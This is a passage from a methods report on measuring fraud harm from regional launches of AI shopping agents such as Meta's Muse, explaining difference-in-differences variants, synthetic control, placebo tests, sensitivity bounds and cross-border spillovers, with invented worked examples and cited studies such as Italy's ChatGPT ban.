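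Comparing absolute changes can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing proportional changes. Suppose reports rise from 40 to 47 in the launched region and from 30 to 36 in the comparison region. In absolute terms, the agent's estimated effect is 7 − 6 = 1 additional report. In proportional terms, reports in the launched region should have risen by 20%, to 48, so the estimated effect is one fewer report.

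The choice depends on what would have changed fraud without the agent. If online shopping grows by 10% everywhere, fake-shop fraud will probably grow by about the same percentage everywhere, so regions with more of it will see a larger absolute rise. If a gang sends the same scam message to an equal share of adults in both regions and equal shares fall for it, the absolute version is more accurate. For fraud reports, the proportional version is usually more plausible, and it also removes stable differences in the share of victims who report. The choice matters less when the launched and comparison regions start at similar levels, because the two versions predict the same number of reports when those levels are equal.

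Researchers often estimate proportional effects by using the logarithm of the number of reports as the outcome. This fails for small areas where some weeks have no reports, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some add 1 to every count first, but this distorts small numbers. A doubling from 1 report to 2 becomes a rise from 2 to 3, or 50%, while a doubling from 100 to 200 becomes a rise of 99%.

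Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, avoids this problem. It assumes that

expected reports(r, t) = adults(r, t) × exp(a(r) + m(t) + β × D(r, t)),

where exp is the exponential function. The constants and the agent's effect now multiply the expected count instead of adding to it, and exp(β) is the ratio of expected reports with the agent to expected reports without it. For the example, β is 0.044 and exp(β) is 1.045, the same 4.5% as before.

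Poisson regression can handle counts of zero, because only the expected count has to be above zero. Suppose the launched region consists of two provinces whose populations stay the same, and reports rise from 0 to 2 in one and from 40 to 44 in the other. The percentage change in the first province is undefined, but with a single launch date Poisson regression in effect compares totals, and the total rises from 40 to 46. The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution exactly, as long as the equation for the expected count is right and the standard errors allow for frauds that occur in clusters.

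Poisson regression with a single β has the same weakness as two-way fixed effects when regions launch on different dates. The researcher can fix it in a similar way, by giving each launch group a separate coefficient for each month after its launch and then averaging the resulting effects with stated weights.

### When only one region launches

If only one region has the agent, there may be no other region that closely resembles it. The synthetic control method therefore compares it with a weighted average of several regions. The researcher chooses weights that make this average track the region with the agent before the launch, then keeps the same weights afterwards. The Vancouver study of ride-hailing built its comparison from other cities this way.

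Here is an invented example with two comparison regions, X and Y:

| Reports per 100,000 adults | Launched region | X | Y | ¼ X + ¾ Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 40 | 28 | 44 | 40 |
| Month 2 | 41 | 32 | 44 | 41 |
| Month 3 | 42 | 30 | 46 | 42 |
| Month 4, after the launch | 46 | 34 | 46 | 43 |

Let w be the weight on X, so that Y has a weight of 1 − w. In month 1, the gap between the launched region and the weighted average is

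40 − [28w + 44(1 − w)] = 16w − 4.

The gap is 12w − 3 in month 2 and 16w − 4 in month 3. The method uses the w that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps. Here, w = ¼ makes all three gaps zero. In month 4 the same weights predict 43 reports, so the estimated effect is 46 − 43 = 3. With real data some gaps will remain, and large gaps before the launch mean the comparison is poor.

A close match can also happen by chance, especially with many comparison regions and few months. Sun, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control*, point out that the weights must stay valid after the launch. They also propose a method that gives a correct estimate if either parallel trends or the synthetic control assumption holds. The method needs data on many individuals in each region, so it would suit a repeated survey about fraud losses better than police totals.

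The standard method, which allows only weights between 0 and 1, fails if the launched region has more fraud than every comparison region. Suppose its reports were 10 higher throughout, at 50, 51, 52 and then 56. No weighted average of X and Y can reach 50. Synthetic difference-in-differences can still be used because its weights only have to keep the gap steady before the launch, not close it. With w = ¼, the gap is 10 in each month before the launch and 56 − 43 = 13 afterwards, so the estimated effect is again 13 − 10 = 3.

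This method also gives weights to the months before the launch, favouring those that best predict how the comparison regions differ after it. Y had 12 more reports than X in month 4. The gap was also 12 in month 2, but 16 in months 1 and 3, so month 2 gets all the weight. From month 2 to month 4, reports rose by 5 in the launched region and by 2 in the weighted average, which gives an effect of 5 − 2 = 3. In practice, the method also discourages putting nearly all the weight on a few regions, so its weights would be less extreme than in this example.

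### Partial launches and withdrawals

Sometimes only part of a region's population can use an agent. Outside the EU and China, iPhone owners can use Siri AI but Android owners cannot. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such cases called triple differences. Suppose that fraud reports per 100,000 people rose by 5 among iPhone owners and 3 among Android owners in the United States, and by 2 and 1 in the EU. The estimated effect on iPhone owners is (5 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 1 additional report per 100,000 people. Fraud may follow different trends in the two regions, as long as the gap between iPhone and Android owners would have changed equally in both without Siri AI. With several launch dates, subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another can give a badly biased result.

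When a company withdraws an agent and later restores it, the launch date alone no longer describes a region's access. The researcher can instead group regions by their full access history, such as "on, off, on", and compare each group with regions whose access did not change. If the comparison regions had the agent throughout, its effect there must have been steady for the comparison to be valid. Some methods reduce the number of groups by assuming that past access has no effect on present outcomes. This is a poor assumption for fraud, which can continue after the agent is withdrawn.

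The table matches common launch patterns to an estimator.

| Launch pattern | Estimator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Several regions launch on one date, others wait | Difference-in-differences | Regions without the agent |
| Several dates, some regions still waiting at the end | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Regions not yet launched |
| Several dates, with parallel trends plausible over a long period before launch | Imputation | All observations without the agent |
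| Several dates, every region launched by the end | Callaway and Sant'Anna, without data from the last launch onwards | Regions not yet launched |
| Any of these, with small counts or zeros | Poisson regression, with a coefficient for each launch group and month | Regions not yet launched |
| One launched region, similar in level to a mix of others | Synthetic control | Weighted average of other regions |
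| One launched region, with a steady gap to the others | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Weighted regions and months |
| Only some people in a region get access | Triple differences | People without access, in both regions |
| Access ends or returns | Difference-in-differences by access history | Regions whose access did not change |

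## Checking that the comparison regions are fair

All of these estimators give a wrong result if something other than the agent changes harm in only one region around the time of the launch. Such an event is a confounder. Researchers have to work out which confounders are likely, which way each would bias the result, and whether the data show signs of them.

### Which way each confounder biases the estimate

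If something other than the agent raises recorded harm in the launched region, or lowers it in the comparison region, the agent will look more harmful than it is. Changes in the opposite direction will make it look safer than it is.

| Confounder | If it affects the launched region | If it affects the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules or a police campaign that prevent fraud | Harm looks too small | Harm looks too large |
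| Faster growth in online shopping | Too large | Too small |
| A rival agent, new model or price cut that adds fraud | Too large | Too small |
| A refund rule or publicity that makes more victims report | Too large | Too small |
| A stronger holiday season | Too large | Too small |

Suppose a regulator delays an agent and tightens fraud rules at the same time. In the earlier invented example, reports rose by 6 in the launched region and by 3 in the comparison region. If stricter rules had prevented 2 reports in the comparison region, reports there would have risen by only 1, and the agent's estimated effect would have been 5 instead of 3.

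Conditions that a regulator attaches to the agent itself are part of the treatment, not confounders. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, reports that Meta made Muse's terms fairer before the British launch on 24 November. The ICO, the data protection regulator, reports in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. An estimate of Muse's harm in Britain should include the effect of these safeguards, although it may not apply to countries without them.

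Companies often launch first where demand is strongest or where shops and payment systems are ready. Muse had 14 retail and travel partners at its British launch, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). If online shopping is already growing faster in the launch region than in the comparison regions, fraud is probably growing faster there too, and the increase will be wrongly attributed to the agent. But banks in a region with good payment systems may be getting better at stopping fraud, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

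New models and rival products released around the same time are hard to avoid. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Meta updated the model behind Muse six days before the American launch, in a week when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made major model announcements. If fraudsters everywhere got better tools that week, most of the effect cancels out when the regions are compared, but a release or price cut in the launched region alone would still bias the comparison.

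A rule that makes banks refund victims can bias the estimate in either direction, because it gives victims a reason to report fraud and banks a reason to prevent it. Police campaigns can also encourage reporting and prevent fraud. A better reporting service can increase reports too. City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026) announced a new national service for reporting fraud on 20 January 2026. If victims find it easier to use than the old one, British reports for 2026 will be higher than those for 2025 even if fraud stays the same. Comparing the summer of 2026 with the autumn avoids this problem, since the new service was running in both.

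Publicity about an agent mostly affects reporting. On the day of Muse's British launch, the CMA and other regulators published a form for people to describe their experiences with AI agents. The form is separate from the police's fraud reports, but news about it might also prompt some victims to contact the police. British reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 to 956 in a year, according to Security Matters, and greater awareness probably explains part of that increase. More reporting of minor cases probably doesn't explain all of it, because the average loss also rose, from about £6,200 to £10,000.

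### How Black Friday could look like an effect of Muse

Muse launched in the UK three days before Black Friday. Gibson (2026) points out that fraudsters time their campaigns for the same weeks as retailers (*How fraudsters cash in during Black Friday and the festive season*).

Losses in the season also vary from year to year. Credit Connect's *Black Friday warning with shoppers urged to protect themselves online* (2024) puts British losses to online shopping fraud at £10.6 million for the winter of 2022–23 and £11.5 million for 2023–24. Neighbourhood Alert's *ONLINE SHOPPING FRAUD* gives £11.8 million for the following winter. Losses then rose by 55%, to £18.3 million, according to *Beware of Black Friday scams warn police*. This increase came a year before Britons had Muse. If Meta had launched Muse in Britain in November 2025, a before-and-after comparison would have made the launch appear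 to have caused the increase.

Subtracting the change in another region helps only if the season is equally strong there. Suppose Muse has no effect on fraud, but weekly shopping fraud reports per million adults rise from 10 to 16 in the UK after the launch, and from 10 to 13 in the EU, where Black Friday is less important. Difference-in-differences then attributes 6 − 3 = 3 extra reports to Muse, even though Muse caused none of them. The comparison covers only the 13 days before the EU got Muse on 7 December, and Black Friday dominates that period.

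Comparing the United States with the EU has a milder form of the same weakness, because the 90-day gap also includes Black Friday. Marsden (2026) reports in *US Secret Service Issues Cyber Warning for Black Friday* that the Secret Service and the FTC both warned the public about holiday scams that November, which may also have increased American reports. The 67-day gap between Canada and the UK is safer because it ended just before Black Friday, although some sales start earlier in November.

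The direction of the seasonal bias depends on the outcome. City of London Police figures show that British reports of all fraud and cybercrime rose by 2% in November 2023 and fell by 11% in December. Judged by that total, an agent launched in late November would seem to prevent fraud. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* explains that reports of investment fraud instead peaked in July and September, when many people check their investments and discover the deception. A September peak in the UK could hide harm from Muse in Canada.

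### Reading an event study

An event study shows whether the regions' trends were already diverging before the launch. The researcher usually sets the last month before launch to zero and measures every other month relative to it. If the trends were parallel, the earlier estimates should be close to zero and show no pattern.

Suppose the monthly estimates are −3, −2, −1 and 0 before the launch and 1, 2 and 3 after it. They rise by 1 each month both before and after the launch, so they don't suggest that the agent had an effect. If the earlier estimates were instead 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, the same three estimates after the launch would be much better evidence of harm. Their gradual rise would also fit with more people using the agent over time.

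Flat estimates before the launch are weak evidence of a fair comparison when the data are noisy or cover only a few months. Suppose the gap between the regions is widening by 1 report a month for reasons unrelated to the launch, and the researcher has only three months of earlier data. The two pre-launch estimates should then be about −2 and −1. If each has a standard error of 2, a test at the 5% level will detect the −2 only about 17% of the time. The same drift creates a false effect that averages 2 reports a month over the first three months after launch.

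Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026) note in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* that such tests can also make the final estimate worse. In the example, the drift is easiest to miss when the gap in the last month before launch is unusually small by chance. That month is the baseline, so a small gap there inflates every later estimate. Studies that pass the test by luck may therefore exaggerate the effect more than studies that never ran it.

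Mikhaeil and Harshaw propose choosing in advance the largest acceptable deviation before the launch. If the observed deviation is larger, the researcher reports no estimate. Otherwise, the researcher reports a confidence interval wide enough to allow for a deviation after the launch as large as those before it. They applied this method to a 2009 pilot in Vietnam that dissolved local councils in some provinces. For cultural programmes and tap water, the deviations were acceptable, and both intervals included zero. For agricultural centres, the earlier trends differed too much, so they reported no estimate.

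A study of a different kind of AI product shows that passing a test can still leave much uncertain about whether a comparison is fair. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) examines Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. These summaries cite general-audience communities on the discussion site Reddit but not adult ones. After AI Overviews expanded internationally in August 2024, the general-audience communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to the adult ones, a rise of 12.0%. The study measures activity rather than harm and compares communities rather than regions, but it includes most of the checks that a study of an agent would need.

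From January to July 2024, the gap in comments between the two kinds of community grew by 0.133 comments a month. With a standard error of 0.326, this was far from significant, so the study passed the test. But the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 0.77 a month. The midpoints of the periods before and after the expansion are nine and a half months apart, so a monthly drift of 0.77 would account for about 7 of the 12.6 extra comments.

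The event study also showed that the estimates for comments in May and June were significantly below the July baseline, which the straight line had missed. Zhang and colleagues point out that Americans had already received AI Overviews in May, so July was probably partly affected. The gap in the number of people commenting was shrinking significantly between January and April, before the American launch. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, which is true only if the gap would have kept shrinking.

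Weekly data would give a study of Muse more estimates before the launch, but it wouldn't cover more holiday seasons. Flat estimates over twelve summer weeks provide almost no evidence about whether two countries will respond equally to Black Friday.

### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A placebo test runs the same analysis where the agent can't have had an effect. If it finds one anyway, the main result is in doubt.

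One version of this check uses a false launch date. Zhang and colleagues tried three dates before the American launch when something else might have changed Reddit's traffic: a licensing deal with Google, a change to Google's search ranking, and Reddit's stock market listing. They compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. None of the three estimates for comments was significant. For the number of people commenting, only the estimate for the stock market listing was significant, with a p-value of 0.003. Chance alone would produce a value that low in at least one of six tests less than 2% of the time, so the groups probably did diverge around the listing, although in the opposite direction to the main result.

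Tests this short are good at detecting sudden jumps but poor at detecting slow drift. The standard errors for comments were about 1, so a jump of 12 would have been obvious, while a drift of 0.77 a month would usually have gone unnoticed.

For Muse, the most useful false launch date is the real date moved to an earlier year. A researcher could pretend that Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2025 and repeat the comparison with the EU. If the comparison showed 3 extra reports, as in the invented Black Friday example, an estimate of 3 for 2026 would be no evidence of harm. An estimate of 5 might suggest an effect of 5 − 3 = 2, but only if the seasonal difference between the regions was the same in both years. The 55% jump in British losses is a reason to test several earlier years.

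The other version keeps the real launch date and changes the outcome. A good placebo outcome responds to the suspected confounder but not to the agent. If the suspected confounder is a change in willingness to report fraud, one option is to count reports of courier fraud, in which criminals persuade victims to hand over cash or bank cards to a courier. A shopping agent has little to do with this crime. If these reports rise in the launched region relative to the comparison region, victims there have probably become more willing to report fraud in general.

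But a rare outcome makes a weak test. Report Fraud's *Over 70s targeted as courier fraud exceeds £21 million in 2025* gives 1,891 British reports for 2025, or about 158 a month. A monthly count of that size would move by 8% or more by chance in about one month in three, so the test could easily miss a change in reporting large enough to explain the 4.5% effect in the earlier example. Courier fraud also can't reveal a difference in holiday shopping, because it doesn't depend on shopping. Detecting that difference requires a group of people who shop online in the same weeks but can't use the agent.

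### A third difference within each region

Meta limits Muse to people aged 18 and over, according to Ortutay. A researcher can therefore compare 18- and 19-year-olds, who are eligible, with 16- and 17-year-olds, who are not. This is the triple differences method, using age instead of the type of phone people own.

| Monthly fraud reports per 100,000 people | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
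| Launched region, aged 18–19 | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Launched region, aged 16–17 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Comparison region, aged 18–19 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Comparison region, aged 16–17 | 27 | 29 | 2 |

Among eligible people, difference-in-differences gives 8 − 4 = 4 extra reports. Among ineligible people, who had no access to the agent, it gives 4 − 2 = 2. Something else, such as publicity, has apparently raised reports in the launched region. Subtracting its effect leaves 4 − 2 = 2 extra reports that the researcher can attribute to the agent.

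As in the iPhone example, the calculation assumes that without the agent, the gap between the two groups would have changed by the same amount in both regions. In the comparison region, the gap grew by 2, from 3 to 5.

This assumption can also fail, because 18-year-olds can get credit cards and may spend more on Black Friday than 16-year-olds. If a stronger holiday season in the launched region added 3 reports in the older group and only 1 in the younger group, the difference of 2 would explain the entire estimate. Choosing narrow age groups on either side of the limit makes this less likely, but the result then applies only to 18- and 19-year-olds, who may use agents differently from older adults.

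The ineligible group must also be unaffected by the agent. If fraudsters use it to target teenagers as well, subtracting the increase among 16- and 17-year-olds removes real harm from the estimate. Teenagers who lie about their age to get access have a similar effect.

Adding a third difference makes the estimate less precise, because it combines the chance variation of four groups. If the two difference-in-differences estimates are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 times that of either one. Zhang and colleagues used a third difference for another purpose, to test whether AI Overviews had a larger effect on communities for opinions and advice than on factual ones. The standard error for comments was 2.5, about twice that of their main estimate.

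### How large a departure would remove the result

None of these checks can show that parallel trends hold exactly, so it is more useful to ask how large a violation would change the conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed the usual method for this, which builds on the idea that regions' trends should not differ much more after a launch than they did before. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the method shows exactly what a reader has to assume to accept a result.

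The researcher finds the largest change in the gap between the regions from one month to the next before the launch. The analysis then assumes that any departure from parallel trends in a month after the launch is at most M times as large. For the first month, and leaving aside chance variation, the true effect lies between

estimate − M × largest earlier change and estimate + M × largest earlier change.

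*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that trends are exactly parallel when M = 0. When M = 1, they can diverge as much in a month as they ever did in a single month before the launch.

Suppose the gap in fraud reports was 9, 10, 9.5 and 10 in the four months before launch and 13 in the month after. The estimated effect is 3, and the largest earlier change was 1. The true effect is between 2 and 4 if M = 1, and between 1 and 5 if M = 2. The range doesn't reach zero until M = 3, so the departure would have to be three times the largest earlier change to account for the whole estimate. If the earlier gaps had been 7, 11, 9 and 10, the largest change would have been 4, and the range would reach zero at M = 0.75.

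Later estimates are less robust because monthly departures from parallel trends can add up. If the largest earlier change was 1, the trends could have diverged by 3M by the third month. At M = 1, that divergence could account for all of an estimated effect of 3 in that month.

Chance variation reduces robustness further. If the first month's estimate of 3 has a standard error of 1, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1, so an M of about 1 would make the estimate non-significant. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the earlier changes, so noisy data widen its confidence intervals but make an ordinary test for parallel trends easier to pass.

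In the Reddit study, the result for comments was no longer significant when M exceeded 0.30, and the result for the number of commenters was no longer significant when M exceeded 0.50. Both results had p-values below 0.001 and came from more than 60 million observations, so a small p-value and a huge dataset don't make a result robust to different trends. These thresholds may be too pessimistic, because the earlier changes include the months when Americans already had AI Overviews. Small departures can also add up over a study this long. Still, the 12% figure deserves much less confidence than its p-value suggests.

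For Muse, the earlier months should include at least one holiday season. Otherwise, even using M = 1 means assuming that Black Friday will separate the regions no more than an ordinary summer month did. *Beyond Pretrends* extends the method so that researchers can weight some earlier periods more heavily than others, and a study of Muse could give most weight to previous autumns.

A different restriction suits regions that were drifting apart at a steady rate. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes how Rambachan and Roth extend the earlier trend in a straight line, then let it bend by a limited amount. In the earlier example, the gap was widening by 1 a month, and extending the line left an effect of 2. If the monthly widening could have changed by up to 0.5 without the agent, the effect is between 1.5 and 2.5.

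### Anticipation and misdated access

All these methods treat the months before launch as unaffected by the agent, but people may change their behaviour once they know it is coming. Canadians had a week's notice of Muse. *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada* (Vegvari, 2026) reported on 11 September that it would arrive "very soon". Britons had at least two weeks' notice, since *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported the plan on 9 November.

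If some people put off purchases until they can use the agent, fraud falls before the launch. The low baseline then makes the agent look more harmful. If fraudsters instead trick impatient people with fake versions of the app, fraud rises early and the agent looks safer. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, expresses this as

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect in the last month before launch − departure from parallel trends after launch.

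If the estimate is 3 reports and the trends are parallel, the true effect is 2 reports if anticipation lowered the baseline by 1, and 4 if it raised the baseline by 1.

An event study can't show which of these happened, because anticipation and diverging trends look the same before a launch. Suppose M = 1 and the only earlier change to examine is a rise of 1 in the gap just before launch. If trends caused all of the rise, the true effect is between 2 and 4. If anticipation caused all of it, there is no sign of diverging trends, so the effect is exactly 4. If anticipation lowered fraud by 1, trends must have widened the gap by 2 to produce the rise, and the effect is between 0 and 4. Fenaroli's method calculates such ranges for many combinations of the two problems.

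Fenaroli applied it to drug coverage under Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people. The coverage began two years after it was announced, so patients may have delayed buying medicines until then. The finding that drug spending rose was less robust after allowing for this delay, but it still held as long as trends diverged no more than they had before.

A simpler remedy is to end the baseline before the announcement, which for the British launch means by 8 November. The trends then have to stay parallel for longer, including during the weeks the researcher leaves out.

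Recording the wrong date for access causes a similar bias. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reports that Muse reached Canada on the afternoon of 18 September, Pacific time, so Canadians had it for only 12 full days that month. Suppose Muse immediately added reports at a rate of 3 a month. A researcher who counted September as the first month with access would estimate an effect of 3 × 12/30 = 1.2. One who used September as the baseline for October would estimate 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Comparing October with August would give the correct answer of 3.

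Partial rollouts and waitlists make the date of access even less clear. Meta described Muse as "rolling out" in the United States on launch day, so some Americans may have gotten access later. *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that on the day Muse reached Canada, its Mac app still had a waitlist meant only for Americans, although Canadians could join it with a workaround. In the Reddit study, dating AI Overviews to the American launch in May instead of the August expansion lowered the estimated rise in comments from 12.0% to 10.1%.

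Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025) show in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* that wrong launch dates also bias estimators designed for staggered launches. A region that seems not to have the agent yet may already have partial access, and using it for comparison brings back the forbidden comparisons. Their corrected estimators use only groups that the wrong dates do not affect.

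They propose a two-step test to find those groups. The researcher first checks whether groups still waiting for a launch followed the same trend as groups that never launch. If so, the researcher looks for changes in each group just before its recorded launch. In a study of computer-based exams in Indonesia, which the government introduced to prevent cheating, they estimated that in 2018 about 15% of schools changed their behaviour before the exams reached them, and in 2019 up to 30% did. The test also suggested that trends were not fully parallel for at least one group of schools, so some of the apparent anticipation may have had other causes.

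This test requires groups that never get Muse, so it can't be run with only Muse's four launch regions. Daily counts of active users from Meta would be more useful because they would show directly when people in each country began using Muse.

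## Dealing with use and harm that cross borders

Those counts might also show people using Muse in countries where Meta had not yet launched it. Every comparison so far has assumed that a launch in one region does not affect the others, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) traces its first formal statement to David Cox in 1958. The assumption fails if people without official access use the agent anyway, or if offenders who have the agent use it against people abroad. A comparison can also mislead when similar agents are already available everywhere, because then there is no region without agents to compare against.

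### When the harm lands abroad

An effect of the launch on people in regions without access is a spillover. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that if trends are otherwise parallel,

difference-in-differences estimate = total effect in the launched region − average spillover in the comparison region.

Suppose that without the agent, fraud would have risen by 2 reports per 100,000 adults in both regions. Access to the agent adds 4 more in the launch region. Offenders there also use it to defraud people in the comparison region, which adds 3 in that region. Reports therefore rise by 6 in the launch region and 5 in the comparison region, so the estimated effect is 6 − 5 = 1. If the regions have equally many adults, the launch caused seven extra reports for every one estimated.

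With a spillover of 4 the estimate would have been zero, and with 5 the agent would have seemed to prevent fraud. Such cancelling out would not be rare. If a gang sends the same messages to equal shares of Americans and Britons, and equal shares fall for them, reports per 100,000 adults rise equally in both countries. The estimate is then zero however many people the gang defrauds. A null result on fraud that offenders commit with agents may therefore be uninformative unless the researcher knows where the victims live.

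Fraud often crosses borders. In the EEA, card fraud is 17 times higher when the recipient of the payment is outside the area, according to Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*. In Cyprus, it is about 24 times more likely in cross-border transactions than in domestic ones (Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026)). This is partly because banks often don't apply the EU's strict identity checks to payments that leave the EEA. The recipient's country also isn't always the offender's, but these figures still make it risky to assume that offenders stay within one region.

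Harm to an agent's own users is more local. If an agent pays a fake shop, the shop can be anywhere, but the loss falls on the agent's user and usually appears in bank records in that user's country. The comparison of Canada with the UK could therefore detect losses among Canadian users, but it would provide very little evidence about fraud that offenders commit with Muse. Offenders in the United States had Muse before either country did and could use it against both, and the Canadian launch added relatively few potential offenders.

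Spillovers can also make an agent look more harmful than it is. If the operators of fake shops shift their advertising to the launched region because agents are easier to fool than people, fraud in the comparison region falls. If the launched region has 4 extra reports and the comparison region has 1 fewer, the estimate is 4 − (−1) = 5.

### People who get in without access

Regional limits can fail to stop many people from using an AI system. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise the wording of early ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that by August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI prohibited it, such as China and Russia. The limits didn't necessarily increase use, since scientists who don't write in English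 every day have more reason to want help. But the gap remained when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. It also appeared before China's first major legally available language model opened to the public, so Chinese substitutes probably don't explain it.

Shoppers may try less hard than scientists to get around regional limits, and an agent that pays for things may need a local card or address as well as an account. But even modest evasion lowers the estimate of harm. In the earlier invented example, 5% of adults in the launched region used the agent, which added 60 fraud reports per 100,000 users, or 3 per 100,000 adults. If 1% of adults in the comparison region also use it, reports there rise by 0.6 per 100,000 adults, and the estimate falls from 3 to 2.4.

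The effect on users is 2.4 divided by the difference in uptake, 4 percentage points, which gives 60, rather than the 48 that comes from dividing by the 5% uptake. This calculation is correct only if the agent harms nobody but its users and harms evaders as much as other users. Evaders may be harder to fool than the average user, because they know more about technology.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Researchers have studied how this affected programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site where much of users' activity is public. ChatGPT was then a chatbot rather than an agent, and the studies measured output rather than harm, but the researchers still had to deal with people getting around the block or switching to other tools.

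The first study was *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The same researchers replaced it a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then examined a much longer period.

| Study | Compared Italy with | GitHub users | Period | Main result |
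|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 8,193 | Two workdays before and two after the ban began | Software releases down about 50% among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 36,358 | Four workdays before and four after | No overall change in output, but a rise among less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4%, and 15.2% among novices |

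The 50% fall in the first study concerns a rare event. Users who listed an organisation published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The effect was no longer significant by the third workday. Broader measures of these users' output did not change significantly, nor did releases by other users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion, comparing Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. On 3 April, the first workday of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52.2 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. The increase averaged 20.6 points over the week. Because people can search for a VPN without using one, they also examined Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry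 points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10%, while the number using its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

The researchers concluded that developers had lost time finding ways around the ChatGPT ban. If so, the brief fall in releases reflected that lost time more than the value of ChatGPT. Withdrawing an agent could similarly increase fraud if users trying to regain access fall for fake copies of it.

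The 2024 study repeated the evasion results but dropped the finding about releases. It measured whether a user produced anything on a given day and found no significant overall change. Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something rose by about 10% in the first two workdays. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. The overall result depends on allowing Italy and the other countries to have different time trends, as the main analysis did, and these are hard to estimate from eight days. Without those trends, overall output rose significantly.

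Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for inexperienced users. They point to their longer observation period as an explanation, since software development takes time. But their weekly estimates show that output had already fallen by 7.9% in the first week of the ban, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of inexperience, and Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar users abroad. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

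The 6.4% fall may be somewhat overstated. Output in Italy was already slipping relative to the comparison countries in the weeks before the ban, although not significantly. The fall is about 4% when measured against only the last four weeks before the ban. Output recovered once access returned, which makes it more likely that the ban had an effect.

To check for evasion, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had VPNs by then. That assumption may be wrong, because interest in VPNs jumped on the first workday in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data. If many developers kept using ChatGPT, the effect of losing it was larger than either group measured.

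The studies also differ on which substitutes were available. The 2024 paper says that two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard, were accessible during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues say they launched in Europe in May 2024 and July 2023, respectively. Both studies report that developers could use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They see no meaningful difference between the two. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also be because some developers switched to Copilot, and the test is too imprecise to rule that out.

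### One more agent, not agents as such

The Italian studies therefore estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT while Copilot was still available. A regional launch likewise shows the effect of adding one agent to the agents people can already use. Suppose 5% of adults start using Muse, but four fifths of them switch from another agent that is just as harmful, so only 1% of adults are new to agents. At 60 extra fraud reports per 100,000 users, the launch adds 0.6 reports per 100,000 adults, although agents as a whole add 3.

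A regulator deciding whether to allow Muse needs the 0.6 figure. This comparison can't provide the figure of 3, which is the one needed to know what agents do to fraud. An estimate of zero could mean that Muse is harmless or that it is just as harmful as the agents it replaced.

American age-verification laws show how readily people switch services. More than 20 states required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and one of the two largest sites complied while the other did not. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states with these laws to weighted averages of states without them. After three months, searches for the compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the non-compliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show how many people switched, but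 a study of the compliant site alone would have greatly overstated the fall in demand.

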